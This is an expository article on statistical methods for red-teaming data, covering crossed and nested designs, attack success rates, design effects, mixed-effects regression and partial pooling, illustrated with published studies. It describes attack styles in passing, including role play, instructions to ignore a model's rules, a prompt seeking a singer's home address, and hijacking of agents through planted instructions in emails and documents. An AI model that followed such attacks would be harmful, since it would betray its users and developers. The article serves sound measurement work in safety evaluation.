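# Hierarchical statistical models for red-teaming data with crossed prompts, raters and models

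## Red-teaming data and why its rows are not independent

In AI safety, red teaming means deliberately attacking a model under controlled conditions to find out what harmful behaviour it will produce. The attacker writes an adversarial prompt, which is a message designed to draw out something the developer trained the model to refuse, such as help with a crime or convincing disinformation. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) describes red teaming as work that developers typically do on their own models to find and fix weaknesses.

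For that purpose a single successful attack is already useful, and no statistics are needed to interpret it. But red-teamers increasingly want numbers too, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, to support claims that one model is safer than another or that a fix worked. To get numbers, they put many prompts to several models and have people or automated judges score the replies. Scores for the same prompt tend to be similar, and so do scores from the same rater. A formula that treats every score as independent will therefore give a result that looks more precise than it is. Hierarchical models, also called multilevel or mixed-effects models, are regressions that account for this grouping.

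### How one score comes about

For *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) had 26 experienced red-teamers write 726 prompts, half with text only and half with text and an image. In one prompt, a fan about to travel to Korea asks for a pop singer's home address and tells the model not to answer that it can't share personal information. The researchers' platform sent every prompt to four models at once and kept one reply from each, for a total of 2,904 replies. Seventeen raters, who did not know which model had written each reply, then scored the replies from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). No rater could score replies to their own prompts. The raters produced 47,408 scores, about 16 per reply.

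A data file from such a study has one row per score, with columns for the prompt, its author, the model, the rater and the score. Chance affects the score in several ways. A different red-teamer would have written a different request. The reply is also random, because a language model normally picks each word from a probability distribution, so it can refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply on the next. Another rater might have given a 2 where this one gave a 3. Because Van Doren and Ford kept one reply per prompt and model, an analyst who finds a surprisingly harmful reply cannot tell whether that model is especially weak against that prompt or the draw was unlucky.

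Automated red-teaming produces data with much the same structure as manual red-teaming. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 38 manual exercises and 190 works on automated ones. They also ran an experiment in which they rewrote the instructions from five human exercises into 45 versions and had an AI attacker aim 100 attacks per version at each of five models. This yielded 20,812 usable replies, all scored by a single AI judge. Attacks generated from the same instructions share an origin, much as prompts written by the same person do.

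### Crossed and nested factors

The invented study below has two authors, four prompts, two models and three raters. A 1 means that the rater judged the reply harmful.

| Author | Prompt | Model | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | X | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ana | 1 | Y | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ana | 2 | X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana | 2 | Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 3 | X | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 3 | Y | 0 | 1 | 0 |
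| Ben | 4 | X | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 4 | Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Statisticians call author, prompt, model and rater *factors*, and they call each individual prompt or rater a *level* of its factor. In a crossed design, every level of one factor is combined with every level of another. Here all four prompts went to both models, and all three raters scored all eight replies. In a nested design, each level of one factor occurs within only one level of another. Here prompts are nested within authors, because prompts 1 and 2 occur only under Ana and prompts 3 and 4 only under Ben.

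Crossing makes comparisons between models fair because models X and Y faced the same prompts and raters, so harder prompts or harsher raters can't explain X's worse record. Some other comparisons are harder because prompts are nested within authors. If Ana's prompts had succeeded far more often than Ben's, the reason could be Ana's skill or just two lucky ideas, and we would need more prompts from each author to tell which.

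A factor can be crossed with some factors and nested within another. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) put 363 scenarios to four newer models, in text and image versions and in both English and Mexican Spanish. Nine native speakers of each language rated every reply in that language, giving 363 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 9 = 52,272 ratings. Raters are crossed with prompts and models but nested within languages, because each panel scored only replies in its own language. A stricter Spanish panel would therefore have the same effect on the overall averages as more harmful Spanish replies.

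### What an attack success rate counts

Researchers usually summarize red-teaming data with the attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues define it formally. A system L turns a prompt P into a reply R = L(P), a judge J scores the reply 1 or 0, and the rate is an average of those scores. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 report an attack success rate.

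The attack success rate depends on what is being averaged. In the invented table, 10 of 24 ratings are positive, or 42%. If a majority of raters decides each reply, attacks succeeded on 3 of 8 replies, or 37.5%. If a prompt counts as successful once it has worked against at least one model, the rate is 2 of 4 prompts, or 50%. The gap grows when attackers can try again. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The higher-scoring method had 392 replies per prompt to choose from, while the other had one. A prompt that works only 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. A rate is therefore hard to interpret unless its author states whether it is a share of attempts or of prompts, and how many attempts each prompt had.

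The measured success rate of an attack also depends on the judge. Wan and colleagues found that 39 of the 76 papers used specialised classifiers, 35 used AI judges, 14 searched for refusal phrases and 13 used human raters, often in combination. When they applied eight automated evaluators to the same replies from two models under one type of attack, the measured success rate against a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

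### How far to trust the average

In the invented table, 42% of the 24 ratings are positive. The *variance* of a set of scores is their average squared distance from the mean. For yes-or-no scores with mean p, it equals p(1 − p), which here is 0.42 × 0.58 = 0.24. The *standard error* is the typical amount the estimate would change if someone repeated the whole study. For n independent scores, it is the square root of variance/n, which here is √(0.24/24) = 0.10. A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 22% to 61%. If the scores were independent, intervals built this way would contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated studies.

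The rows are not independent. Prompt 1 drew five positive ratings out of six and prompt 2 drew none, so repeating the study with four new prompts could easily give a quite different result. An analyst can allow for this by averaging the ratings for each prompt (83%, 0%, 67% and 17%) and computing the standard error from those four averages, which gives 0.20, twice the earlier figure. The interval now runs from 3% to 81%, which is still too narrow because the factor of 1.96 assumes many more than four prompts.

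The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, measures how strongly members of a group resemble each other:

ρ = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

ρ is 0 when belonging to a group makes no difference and 1 when all members of a group are identical. For the prompts in the table, the two variances are about 0.13 and 0.15, so ρ is about 0.47.

From ρ follows the cost of grouping. Suppose a group holds m scores, each with variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², where the second term comes from the pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average, (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Independent scores would give just σ²/m. The extra factor is the *design effect*:

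design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of scores divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent scores that would carry as much information about the average. In the table each prompt has six ratings, so the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.47 = 3.3, and the standard error should grow by a factor of √3.3, or about 1.8, close to the doubling found directly.

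Suppose nine people rate a single reply and ρ = 0.6. The design effect is 1 + 8 × 0.6 = 5.8, so the nine ratings carry about as much information as 9/5.8 = 1.6 independent ones. Adding raters barely helps, because the effective number of ratings approaches a limit of 1/ρ, or about 1.7, as the number of raters m grows. A thousand raters would show very precisely how people judge that one reply but would provide almost no information about other replies.

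A value of 0.6 is high compared with other fields. In education research, where the groups are classes or seminars, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most intraclass correlations between 0 and 0.20. Even small values matter when groups are large. With ρ = 0.01, according to *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, standard errors must be multiplied by 1.04 for groups of 10, 1.41 for groups of 100 and 3.31 for groups of 1,000.

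Red-teaming studies often grow in just the direction that helps least. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, took the 726 prompts from the 2025 study, put them to four successor models and collected 34,848 further ratings, for a total of 82,256. They learned a good deal about four more models, but the file still contains only 726 prompts, written as 363 pairs. (The design effect as given here concerns an average. A comparison between two models on the same prompts suffers less, because part of each prompt's effect cancels out.)

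### A large early dataset

Anthropic, the AI company, released a human red-teaming dataset in August 2022 that has nearly all of these features. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 US crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks between November 2021 and June 2022. Their targets came in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters) and four types:

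- a plain language model;
- the same model prompted with example conversations to be helpful, honest and harmless;
- a version that generated sixteen replies and showed only the two that an automated scorer ranked least harmful;
- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The researchers assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which model they had. An attack was a conversation, usually of one to four turns. At every turn the worker saw two candidate replies and picked the more harmful, so the attacker had two chances per turn to get a harmful one. After each conversation, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. A model trained on the workers' choices also scored how harmless each reply was, and the researchers kept the lowest score in each conversation.

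The public file contains the transcript, the model's size and type, the self-rating, the automated score, an anonymous worker number and the recruitment platform. It also contains the worker's short description of the plan and a harmlessness score for that description. A random sample of 1,000 conversations has topic tags. Three reviewers re-rated the success of 1,000 attacks, with low agreement, but the datasheet lists no field for their ratings.

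About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, or some 620 each. A few workers filled in one template over and over, asking for an insulting term for one group after another. Even if attacks by the same worker had an intraclass correlation of only 0.01, the design effect would be about 7, and these 31,000 attacks would carry about as much information as 4,300 independent ones. The number of attacks per model is also uneven. The prompted 52-billion-parameter model received 17,739 because the researchers needed them as training data, while the other eleven models received between 1,151 and 3,081 each. Attacks are nested within models because each conversation took place with only one model.

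### What a mixed-effects model adds to an average

A simple average gives every row the same weight and ignores which AI model, prompt and rater produced it. A mixed-effects model describes each score as an overall level plus shifts for the AI model under test, the prompt and the rater. The AI models usually enter as *fixed effects*, with a separate quantity for each system, because the study is about those systems. Prompts and raters enter as *random effects*, which the regression treats as draws from a distribution whose spread it estimates.

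For yes-or-no scores, the contributions add up on the *logit* scale, which is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, 20% has −1.4 and 90% has 2.2. Sums on this scale always convert back to a probability between 0 and 1. Adding 1 to the logit always multiplies the odds by 2.7, but the change in probability depends on the starting point. A probability of 50% rises to 73%, while 1% rises only to 2.7%.

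An average does not show the estimated spread between prompts. In the bilingual study, Ford and colleagues found a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 1.74 between prompts on the logit scale. If a typical prompt succeeds against an AI model 20% of the time, a prompt one standard deviation stronger would succeed 59% of the time, and a prompt one standard deviation weaker would succeed 4% of the time.

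The regression also corrects for uneven data, such as when more of the skilled attackers tested one AI model than another. Ganguli and colleagues ran this check with a random effect for each worker, and their main results held. The regression also improves estimates for single prompts. Prompt 2 in the invented table failed six times out of six, but that doesn't mean it can never work. The regression moves its estimate part of the way towards the average, and moves it further when the prompt has fewer ratings. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*.

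A regression cannot separate effects that the study design confounds. Workers in Ganguli and colleagues' study scored their own attacks, so in an analysis of those self-ratings, a worker's random effect combines skill at attacking with generosity in scoring. Separating the two requires a rating from another source, which in the public file is the automated harmlessness score.

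## Success on the tested prompts and success on prompts like them

A red team that measures a 10% attack success rate may want to know how often its own prompts succeed, or how often prompts of that kind succeed, including ones nobody has written yet. The quantity a study sets out to estimate is called its *estimand*. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates two estimands for AI benchmarks. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of items in the benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential items similar to those.

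In red-teaming, a successful attack takes the place of a correct answer. Let pᵢ be the probability that prompt i draws a harmful reply on a single attempt. The first estimand is the average of pᵢ over the n prompts tested. The second is the average over the population of prompts that the tested ones represent. Chouldechova and colleagues use the second, defining attack success as the probability of success for a prompt drawn from a stated distribution of harmful requests.

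If every prompt has the same number of attempts, the observed success rate is the natural estimate of success on both the tested prompts and prompts like them, but the margins of error differ. Even the estimate for the tested prompts has a margin of error, because the model's replies are partly random and a second run would produce a slightly different count.

### The two standard errors

Suppose a study samples K replies to each of n prompts and a single judge scores each reply 1 or 0. Scores for prompt i have variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the average of K independent scores has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K. Let W be the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) across the prompts, which is the typical variance within a prompt. The overall rate is the average of n such prompt averages, so its variance is W/K divided by n:

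standard error for the tested prompts = √(W/(nK))

For the population there is a further source of error, because another set of n prompts would have had a different average pᵢ. If B is the variance of pᵢ between prompts, the average over n randomly chosen prompts has variance B/n. By the law of total variance, the two parts add:

standard error for the population = √(B/n + W/(nK))

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies this decomposition to language-model tests and treats the questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population". Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the part from B *data noise* and the part from W *prediction noise*.

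A common shortcut pools all nK replies and treats them as independent. With an overall rate of p, each reply then has variance p(1 − p), which equals B + W, so the shortcut gives a standard error of √((B + W)/(nK)). This is too large for the tested prompts, because B should not be included. For the population, it is too small whenever K is more than 1, because it divides B by the number of replies instead of the number of prompts.

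### An example with 200 prompts

Take 200 prompts with five samples each, for 1,000 replies. Suppose 20 of the prompts succeed 80% of the time and the other 180 succeed 2.2% of the time. The average success rate is 10%, and the two variances are:

W = (20 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 180 × 0.022 × 0.978)/200 = 0.035

B = (20 × 0.70² + 180 × 0.078²)/200 = 0.054

| What the margin is meant to cover | Standard error | 95% margin |
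|---|---|---|
| The 200 tested prompts | √(0.035/1,000) = 0.6 points | ±1.2 points |
| The population of similar prompts | √(0.054/200 + 0.035/1,000) = 1.7 points | ±3.4 points |
| 1,000 rows wrongly treated as independent | √(0.090/1,000) = 0.9 points | ±1.9 points |

The pooled margin of ±1.9 is 1.6 times as wide as it should be for the tested prompts and a little over half as wide as it should be for the population. The design effect gives the same answer for the population. The intraclass correlation is 0.054/0.090, or about 0.6, so with five samples per prompt, the margin should be √(1 + 4 × 0.6) = 1.8 times the pooled one.

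Errors of this size occur in real data. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, running each problem five times under each of two instruction templates. For the typical model, the pooled interval was 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the 99 tested problems.

The true pᵢ are unknown in a real study, so an analyst has to estimate B and W. The population margin is easier to estimate because the standard deviation of the n observed prompt rates, divided by √n, already includes both sources of error. The margin for the tested prompts requires W alone, which can be estimated only from disagreement between repeated replies to the same prompt. A study that keeps one reply per prompt and model, as Van Doren and Ford's did, cannot estimate W. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs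 per problem were enough.

### Why repeated sampling has a limit

Taking more samples per prompt shrinks W/(nK) but does not change B/n. With 100 samples of each of the 200 prompts, or 20,000 replies, the margin for the tested prompts falls from ±1.2 to ±0.3 points. The population margin falls only from ±3.4 to ±3.2, and further samples of these prompts will not lower it. Pooling the 20,000 replies would give a margin of ±0.4.

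The remaining error comes from which prompts happened to be in the set. Another draw of 200 could easily include 26 strong prompts where this one had 20, and its true average would then be about 12%. Extra samples would measure that 12% very exactly, but they wouldn't bring it any closer to the population's 10%. One reply to each of 1,000 different prompts would give a population margin of ±1.9 points for the same number of replies as the original study. (Here the pooled formula is correct, since each prompt appears once.)

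How much repetition helps depends on the ratio of W to B. Going from one sample per prompt to infinitely many divides the population variance by 1 + W/B. Zhou and colleagues measured a median of 1.34 for this factor, so unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's interval by only 14%. On average, a model solved about 80% of the problems either every time or never, so there was little randomness to average out. They used a fairly low *temperature* (the setting for randomness in the replies) of 0.3, and repetition could help more at a higher one. The factor is 3 in Miller's example, where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

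Comparisons between models on the same questions are a partial exception. Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in these comparisons, so averaging several answers per question can make them considerably more precise, although it can't remove the remaining data noise.

Lowering the temperature to zero does not get around the limit. The model then gives (nearly) the same reply every time, so W disappears, but a prompt that worked 60% of the time may now always work, and one that worked 40% of the time may never work. In Miller's evenly spread example, this triples B from 1/12 to 1/4. Lowering the temperature also changes the system under test, which is a problem if users will run the model at a higher temperature.

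The two margins differ most when every prompt either always or never succeeds. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) describes a benchmark where half the items always succeed and half never do. Every run gives 50%, so the result for the fixed set has no sampling error. With 200 such prompts, the population margin would still be ±6.9 points.

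### NIST's comparison of 22 models

Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). They compared three ways of computing an interval. The simplest divides the standard deviation of the results by √n. The second also needs no regression but uses repeated trials on each question. The third is a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a mixed-effects model for yes-or-no outcomes.

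All three methods gave similar accuracy estimates, but their intervals differed. In the GPQA-Diamond results shown in NIST's summary of the report, the simple intervals for benchmark accuracy were much wider than the second method's, because they include variation from which questions are chosen, and a benchmark's questions are fixed. For generalized accuracy, the simple intervals were valid but the widest of the three, and the GLMM's were the narrowest.

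The GLMM needs more assumptions to achieve this. It usually assumes that the questions' effects follow a bell curve on the logit scale and add to the model's own effect. The 200 prompts in the example above break the first assumption because they form two clumps, at logits of about 1.4 and −3.8, with nothing between. NIST claims the advantage only for a well-specified GLMM, and notes that the method offers some ways to check its assumptions. Those checks matter more for red-teaming, where a few prompts may nearly always work and most almost never do. NIST's evidence comes from questions with correct answers, so it doesn't establish how much narrower the intervals would be for attacks.

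The GLMM can also separate B from W. A group of the models scored roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one made up of word problems about small tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their performance varied more from question to question on the table task. If both tasks had the same number of questions and trials, the table task would have a narrower margin of error for its own questions and a wider one for new questions.

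Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Wang gives a simple example. Two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, each giving the same answers every time, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. The second model is certainly better on those 100 questions. But with another 100 questions, each score could easily move by five, so there's no good reason to expect the second model to score higher again. The reverse, a significant difference in generalized accuracy but not in benchmark accuracy, can't happen with the two formulas above, because the population margin is never the smaller one. In Zhou and colleagues' ranking, the intervals for new problems didn't settle the order of 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs of models.

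### Regression tests, release decisions and public claims

Evaluators should choose an estimand before they run a test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises them to start with why they are testing, since the purpose shapes every later choice. The guidance is mainly about capability tests and excludes red-teaming, but this advice applies equally to red-teaming.

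A regression test checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, such tests should have a pass rate of nearly 100%, and teams can run them on a static bank of tasks. A red team's equivalent is a list of known attacks that it repeats after each update. Here the right estimand is success on the tested prompts. Suppose an update raises the success rate in the 200-prompt example from 10% to 12%. The margin for the difference is about ±1.7 points, so the team can be fairly confident that the model has become worse on its list. The pooled formula would give ±2.7 points, and the team might dismiss the change as chance. A good result on the list is weak evidence about new attacks, though, especially if the developer has trained the model on those prompts.

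For a release decision, the population figure is the relevant one, because attackers will write their own prompts. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI likewise requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, which the International Network explains as whether test results generalise to real-world conditions. The ±3.4 points should be read as a minimum, because it covers only chance variation in which prompts were drawn and assumes that they are a random sample, which is often doubtful in red-teaming.

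If the decision depends on attackers who retry, the estimand should be the probability of success within a stated number of attempts. In the example, about 160 of the 180 weak prompts would fail all five times and look safe, yet each would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Ye shows that when the number of attempts is far larger than the number of samples per prompt, the data can support only a lower bound on the rate.

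The right margin for a public claim depends on its wording. "Attacks succeeded in 10% of attempts on these 200 prompts" is about the tested prompts, so ±1.2 is the right margin. "The model resists 90% of jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's refusals) is about the population. Comparisons between models are less settled. Ye treats a comparison of two models on the same problems as being about those problems, while Wang argues that most tests are meant to measure an underlying ability, so data noise must be counted. Wang's view fits public safety claims better, since readers of a claim that one model is safer than another will rarely care about the particular prompts.

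Official reports don't always specify the estimand. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluates a Chinese open-weight model. One test measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in the emails, calendar events or documents that an AI agent reads. For each combination of model, attacker task and type of material, CAISI picked the best of 31 public attacks on a development set and scored it on a separate test set, so that the choice of attack wouldn't inflate the measured rate. The caption gives standard errors but doesn't specify whether they are for the tested scenarios or for scenarios like them.

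None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. Because the observed rate is zero, both formulas give a margin of zero, which is too small for a claim about new scenarios. A better upper limit is the true rate p at which n attempts would still have a 5% chance of all failing. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/n, or 1.5% for 200 independent prompts tried once each.

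## The crossed mixed-effects model, term by term

Suppose rater k reads the r-th reply that AI model j gave to prompt i, and records a 1 if it is harmful and a 0 if it isn't. Let p be the probability of a 1. A full regression for a crossed red-teaming study adds six terms on the logit scale:

logit(p) = βⱼ + uᵢ + vₖ + wᵢⱼ + zⱼₖ + eᵢⱼᵣ

The AI model's term, βⱼ, is a fixed effect. The other five are random effects, each drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The regression estimates a separate standard deviation for each curve. The invented values below show how the terms combine for a single rating.

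| Term | Source | Value | Running total | Probability of a harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| βⱼ | AI model | −2.0 | −2.0 | 12% |
| uᵢ | Prompt | +1.5 | −0.5 | 38% |
| vₖ | Rater | +0.4 | −0.1 | 48% |
| wᵢⱼ | Prompt-by-model interaction | −0.8 | −0.9 | 29% |
| zⱼₖ | Rater-by-model interaction | +0.1 | −0.8 | 31% |
| eᵢⱼᵣ | Particular reply | +1.0 | +0.2 | 55% |

### What the terms stand for

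βⱼ is the AI model's logit when all the random effects are zero, meaning an average prompt, an average rater and an average reply. The prompt effect uᵢ raises or lowers the odds by the same factor against every AI model, and the rater effect vₖ does the same for a harsh or lenient rater.

The prompt-by-model interaction wᵢⱼ allows a prompt to be unusually effective against one AI model. A role-play prompt might work well only on the AI model whose developer never trained it to resist role-play. Without this term, a prompt that multiplies the odds of success by ten against one AI model must multiply them by ten against all the others.

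The rater-by-model interaction zⱼₖ covers raters who are harsher on some AI models than on others. For example, automated judges tend to give higher grades to outputs from their own model family, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Human raters who don't know which AI model they are reading can still react to its style.

The reply term eᵢⱼᵣ represents the randomness in the text the AI model generates. All raters of a reply share this term because they read the same text. Even if all six terms were known, the score would still be random, because a rater who is 55% likely to call a reply harmful might or might not do so.

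These terms rest on assumptions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists exchangeability, additivity and independence for a similar decomposition. Prompts are exchangeable if an analyst who hasn't seen the results has no reason to expect one to do better than another. If there is a reason, such as a known difference in attack strategy, that difference should enter the regression as a predictor. Additivity means effects sum on the logit scale, apart from the listed interactions. Independence means the variances of the random effects can be added. Averaging over more prompts or replies shrinks only the random parts, so if the whole study used one temperature setting, adding prompts won't show what would have happened at another.

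The equation could include more terms. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on sizing AI-judged benchmarks, also includes an item-by-judge interaction and a three-way interaction of system, item and judge. In red-teaming, an item-by-judge term would account for a rater who is strict about drugs but relaxed about disinformation.

### Which repetitions separate which terms

Suppose a study keeps one reply per prompt and AI model, and one rater scores it. The analyst can still estimate the prompt effects, because each prompt was given to several AI models, and the rater effects, provided each rater scored many prompts. But the analyst can't estimate the interaction wᵢⱼ and the reply term eᵢⱼᵣ separately, because one score isn't enough to tell whether the AI model is especially weak against that prompt, the reply happened to be bad, or the rater was inconsistent. Barr (2013) gives the general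 rule in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* that with a single observation per combination, variation of this kind is indistinguishable from random error.

Having several raters per reply partly solves the problem. If 16 people agree about a reply more than the prompt's general strength and their own habits would predict, something about that combination of prompt and AI model matters. But because they all read the same text, we can estimate only the sum wᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼᵣ from their agreement, not each term separately.

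Separating wᵢⱼ from eᵢⱼᵣ requires several replies from the same AI model to the same prompt. If all of them are harmful while the other AI models refuse, the cause is wᵢⱼ, and if some are harmful and others are refusals, the cause is eᵢⱼᵣ. Estimating all the terms requires several raters per reply as well as several replies per prompt. *Ask Which, Not How Good* runs every combination in its design three times for the same reason, since the three-way interaction can't be separated from the residual noise with only one run. Estimating the rater-by-model term requires each rater to score many replies from every AI model, as happens in a crossed design.

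The wrong kind of repetition can be misleading. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using AI models to rate language learners' answers, the "prompts" are rating instructions and each "run" repeats the same instructions with the same AI rater. Any bias in that pairing of instructions and rater recurs in every run, so high agreement between runs supports conclusions about that pairing only. Likewise, a red team that runs one automated judge ten times on each reply learns how consistent the judge is, but not whether another judge would agree.

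### Harm ratings with more than two levels

Many studies collect ratings from 1 to 5 instead of yes-or-no scores. An analyst could turn them into yes-or-no scores by counting anything above 1 as a success, but then a mildly harmful reply and an extremely harmful one count the same. The usual alternative is a cumulative logit model. Write η for the sum of the six terms. The regression estimates four increasing thresholds τ₁ to τ₄, one for each gap between neighbouring ratings, and sets

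logit(probability of a rating above c) = η − τ_c

Suppose the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and η is −1. The probability of a rating above 1 is then 27%, and the probability of a rating above 3 is 5%. Raising η by 2.26 increases these to 78% and 32%. Both changes multiply the odds by 9.6, because the model assumes one odds ratio for all four thresholds. This assumption allows a single number to summarize the difference between two AI models. It fails if one AI model produces more mildly harmful replies than another but fewer extremely harmful ones. It also fails for raters who avoid the ends of the scale.

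### Fitting by likelihood and by Bayesian methods

Likelihood fitting searches for the fixed effects and standard deviations that make the recorded scores most probable. For each set of values it tries, the computer averages the probability of the scores over all possible values of the random effects, because these are not observed directly. *Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?*, on medical data grouped by household and village, describes the procedure as integrating the likelihood over the random effects and then maximising it.

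In a nested study, the integral splits into small ones, one for each village, but in a crossed study it doesn't, because each rater connects all the prompts they scored. With 363 prompts and 18 raters, the model requires a single integral over 381 unknowns. Software therefore often uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces the function inside the integral with a bell curve centred on the function's peak. *Use of a health information exchange system in the emergency care* applied this approximation to a crossed regression in which the same child could visit several emergency departments.

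Bayesian fitting starts from a *prior*, a distribution that states which values are plausible before the data come in. Combining the prior with the data gives the *posterior* distribution, from which a computer draws thousands of samples. The range containing 95% of the samples is a 95% *credible interval*. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), who present the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* framework and software package, recommend this approach for AI evaluations, especially those with fewer than 20 data points. They give the example of a test with a safety threshold of 25%. A score of 24.9% is hardly more reassuring than 25.1%, and a posterior helps because it gives the probability that the true rate is above the threshold. However, the analyst has to choose priors and check that the sampling has converged, which Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge makes the method harder to use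 than a t-test.

Ford and colleagues used Bayesian fitting for the bilingual study. Their prior for each fixed effect was a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, which puts about 95% of the probability between −4 and 4 on the logit scale. For the standard deviations of the random effects, they used an exponential distribution with mean 1. They ran four separate sampling chains of 2,000 steps, discarded the first half of each and checked that the chains agreed. Agreement shows that the computation worked, but the equation could still contain the wrong terms.

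### How strongly partial pooling pulls

Partial pooling moves a prompt's own estimate towards the average. In the simplest case, with K independent replies per prompt and one judge, the pooled estimate is

λ × (the prompt's own success rate) + (1 − λ) × (the overall success rate)

with the weight λ = B/(B + W/K), where B and W are again the variances between and within prompts. The weight is near 1 when prompts differ a lot or have many replies, and near 0 when they are all alike or have hardly any data.

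In the earlier example with 200 prompts, B was 0.054, W was 0.035 and the overall rate was 10%. A prompt tried once gets a weight of 0.61, so a single success gives a pooled estimate of 0.61 × 100% + 0.39 × 10% = 65%. A prompt tried five times gets a weight of 0.89, and five successes give 90%. The 90% estimate is too high, because no prompt in the example succeeds more than 80% of the time. The formula uses only means and variances, so it doesn't account for the prompts forming two clumps.

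A mixed-effects regression pools on the logit scale, where the behaviour is similar but there is no exact weight. Suppose a typical prompt succeeds 20% of the time and the standard deviation between prompts is 1.74 on the logit scale. If a prompt fails on its only attempt, its most probable logit corresponds to a success rate of 14%. After five failures in a row the rate is 7%, and after twenty it is 3%. The raw success rate would be 0% in all three cases.

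Luettgau and colleagues apply the same idea to whole benchmarks, so that a low score on one reasoning test lowers the estimate for another. For red-teaming, pooling has the drawback of also lowering the estimate for a dangerous prompt that has had only a few attempts. A team looking for individual vulnerabilities to fix should keep the list of raw successes alongside the pooled estimates.

### A typical prompt and the average over prompts

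Van Doren and Ford fitted a logistic mixed-effects regression to their 47,408 ratings of replies to 726 prompts. The fixed effects were the AI model, the modality (text only, or text with an image), the attack strategy, the category of harm and the method of combining text with an image, plus an interaction between AI model and modality. Each prompt (uᵢ in the full equation) and each of the 17 raters (vₖ) had a *random intercept*, which shifts the logit by the same amount for every AI model.

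The estimated variance was 3.67 between prompts and 0.43 between raters, which correspond to standard deviations of 1.92 and 0.66. A prompt one standard deviation stronger than average therefore has 6.8 times the odds of success of an average prompt, while a rater one standard deviation harsher than average has 1.9 times the odds of calling a reply harmful.

Mistral's Pixtral 12B was the most vulnerable of the four AI models, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least. Role play was the most effective of the six named strategies, and telling the AI model to ignore its instructions was the least effective. Text-only prompts succeeded slightly more often overall than prompts with images (35% against 31%), but the reverse was true for Alibaba's Qwen VL Plus.

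Van Doren and Ford also report a model-based probability for each AI model, and these differ markedly from the observed rates. (The observed rate is the share of an AI model's replies judged harmful.)

| AI model | Model-based probability | Converted to an average over prompts and raters | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.8% | 9.3% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 15.5% | 19% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 30.9% | 37.4% | 39% |
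| Pixtral 12B | 71.5% | 64.4% | 62% |

The model-based figures set the random effects to zero, so they describe a typical prompt and a typical rater. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the typical prompt has a logit of −3.54 and a success rate of 2.8%. A prompt one standard deviation stronger succeeds 16.5% of the time, and one a standard deviation weaker succeeds 0.4% of the time. The stronger prompt gains almost 14 points while the weaker one loses little more than 2, so the average over all prompts is well above 2.8%. Typical prompts succeed against Pixtral 12B most of the time, so its average over all prompts is below the typical prompt's success rate.

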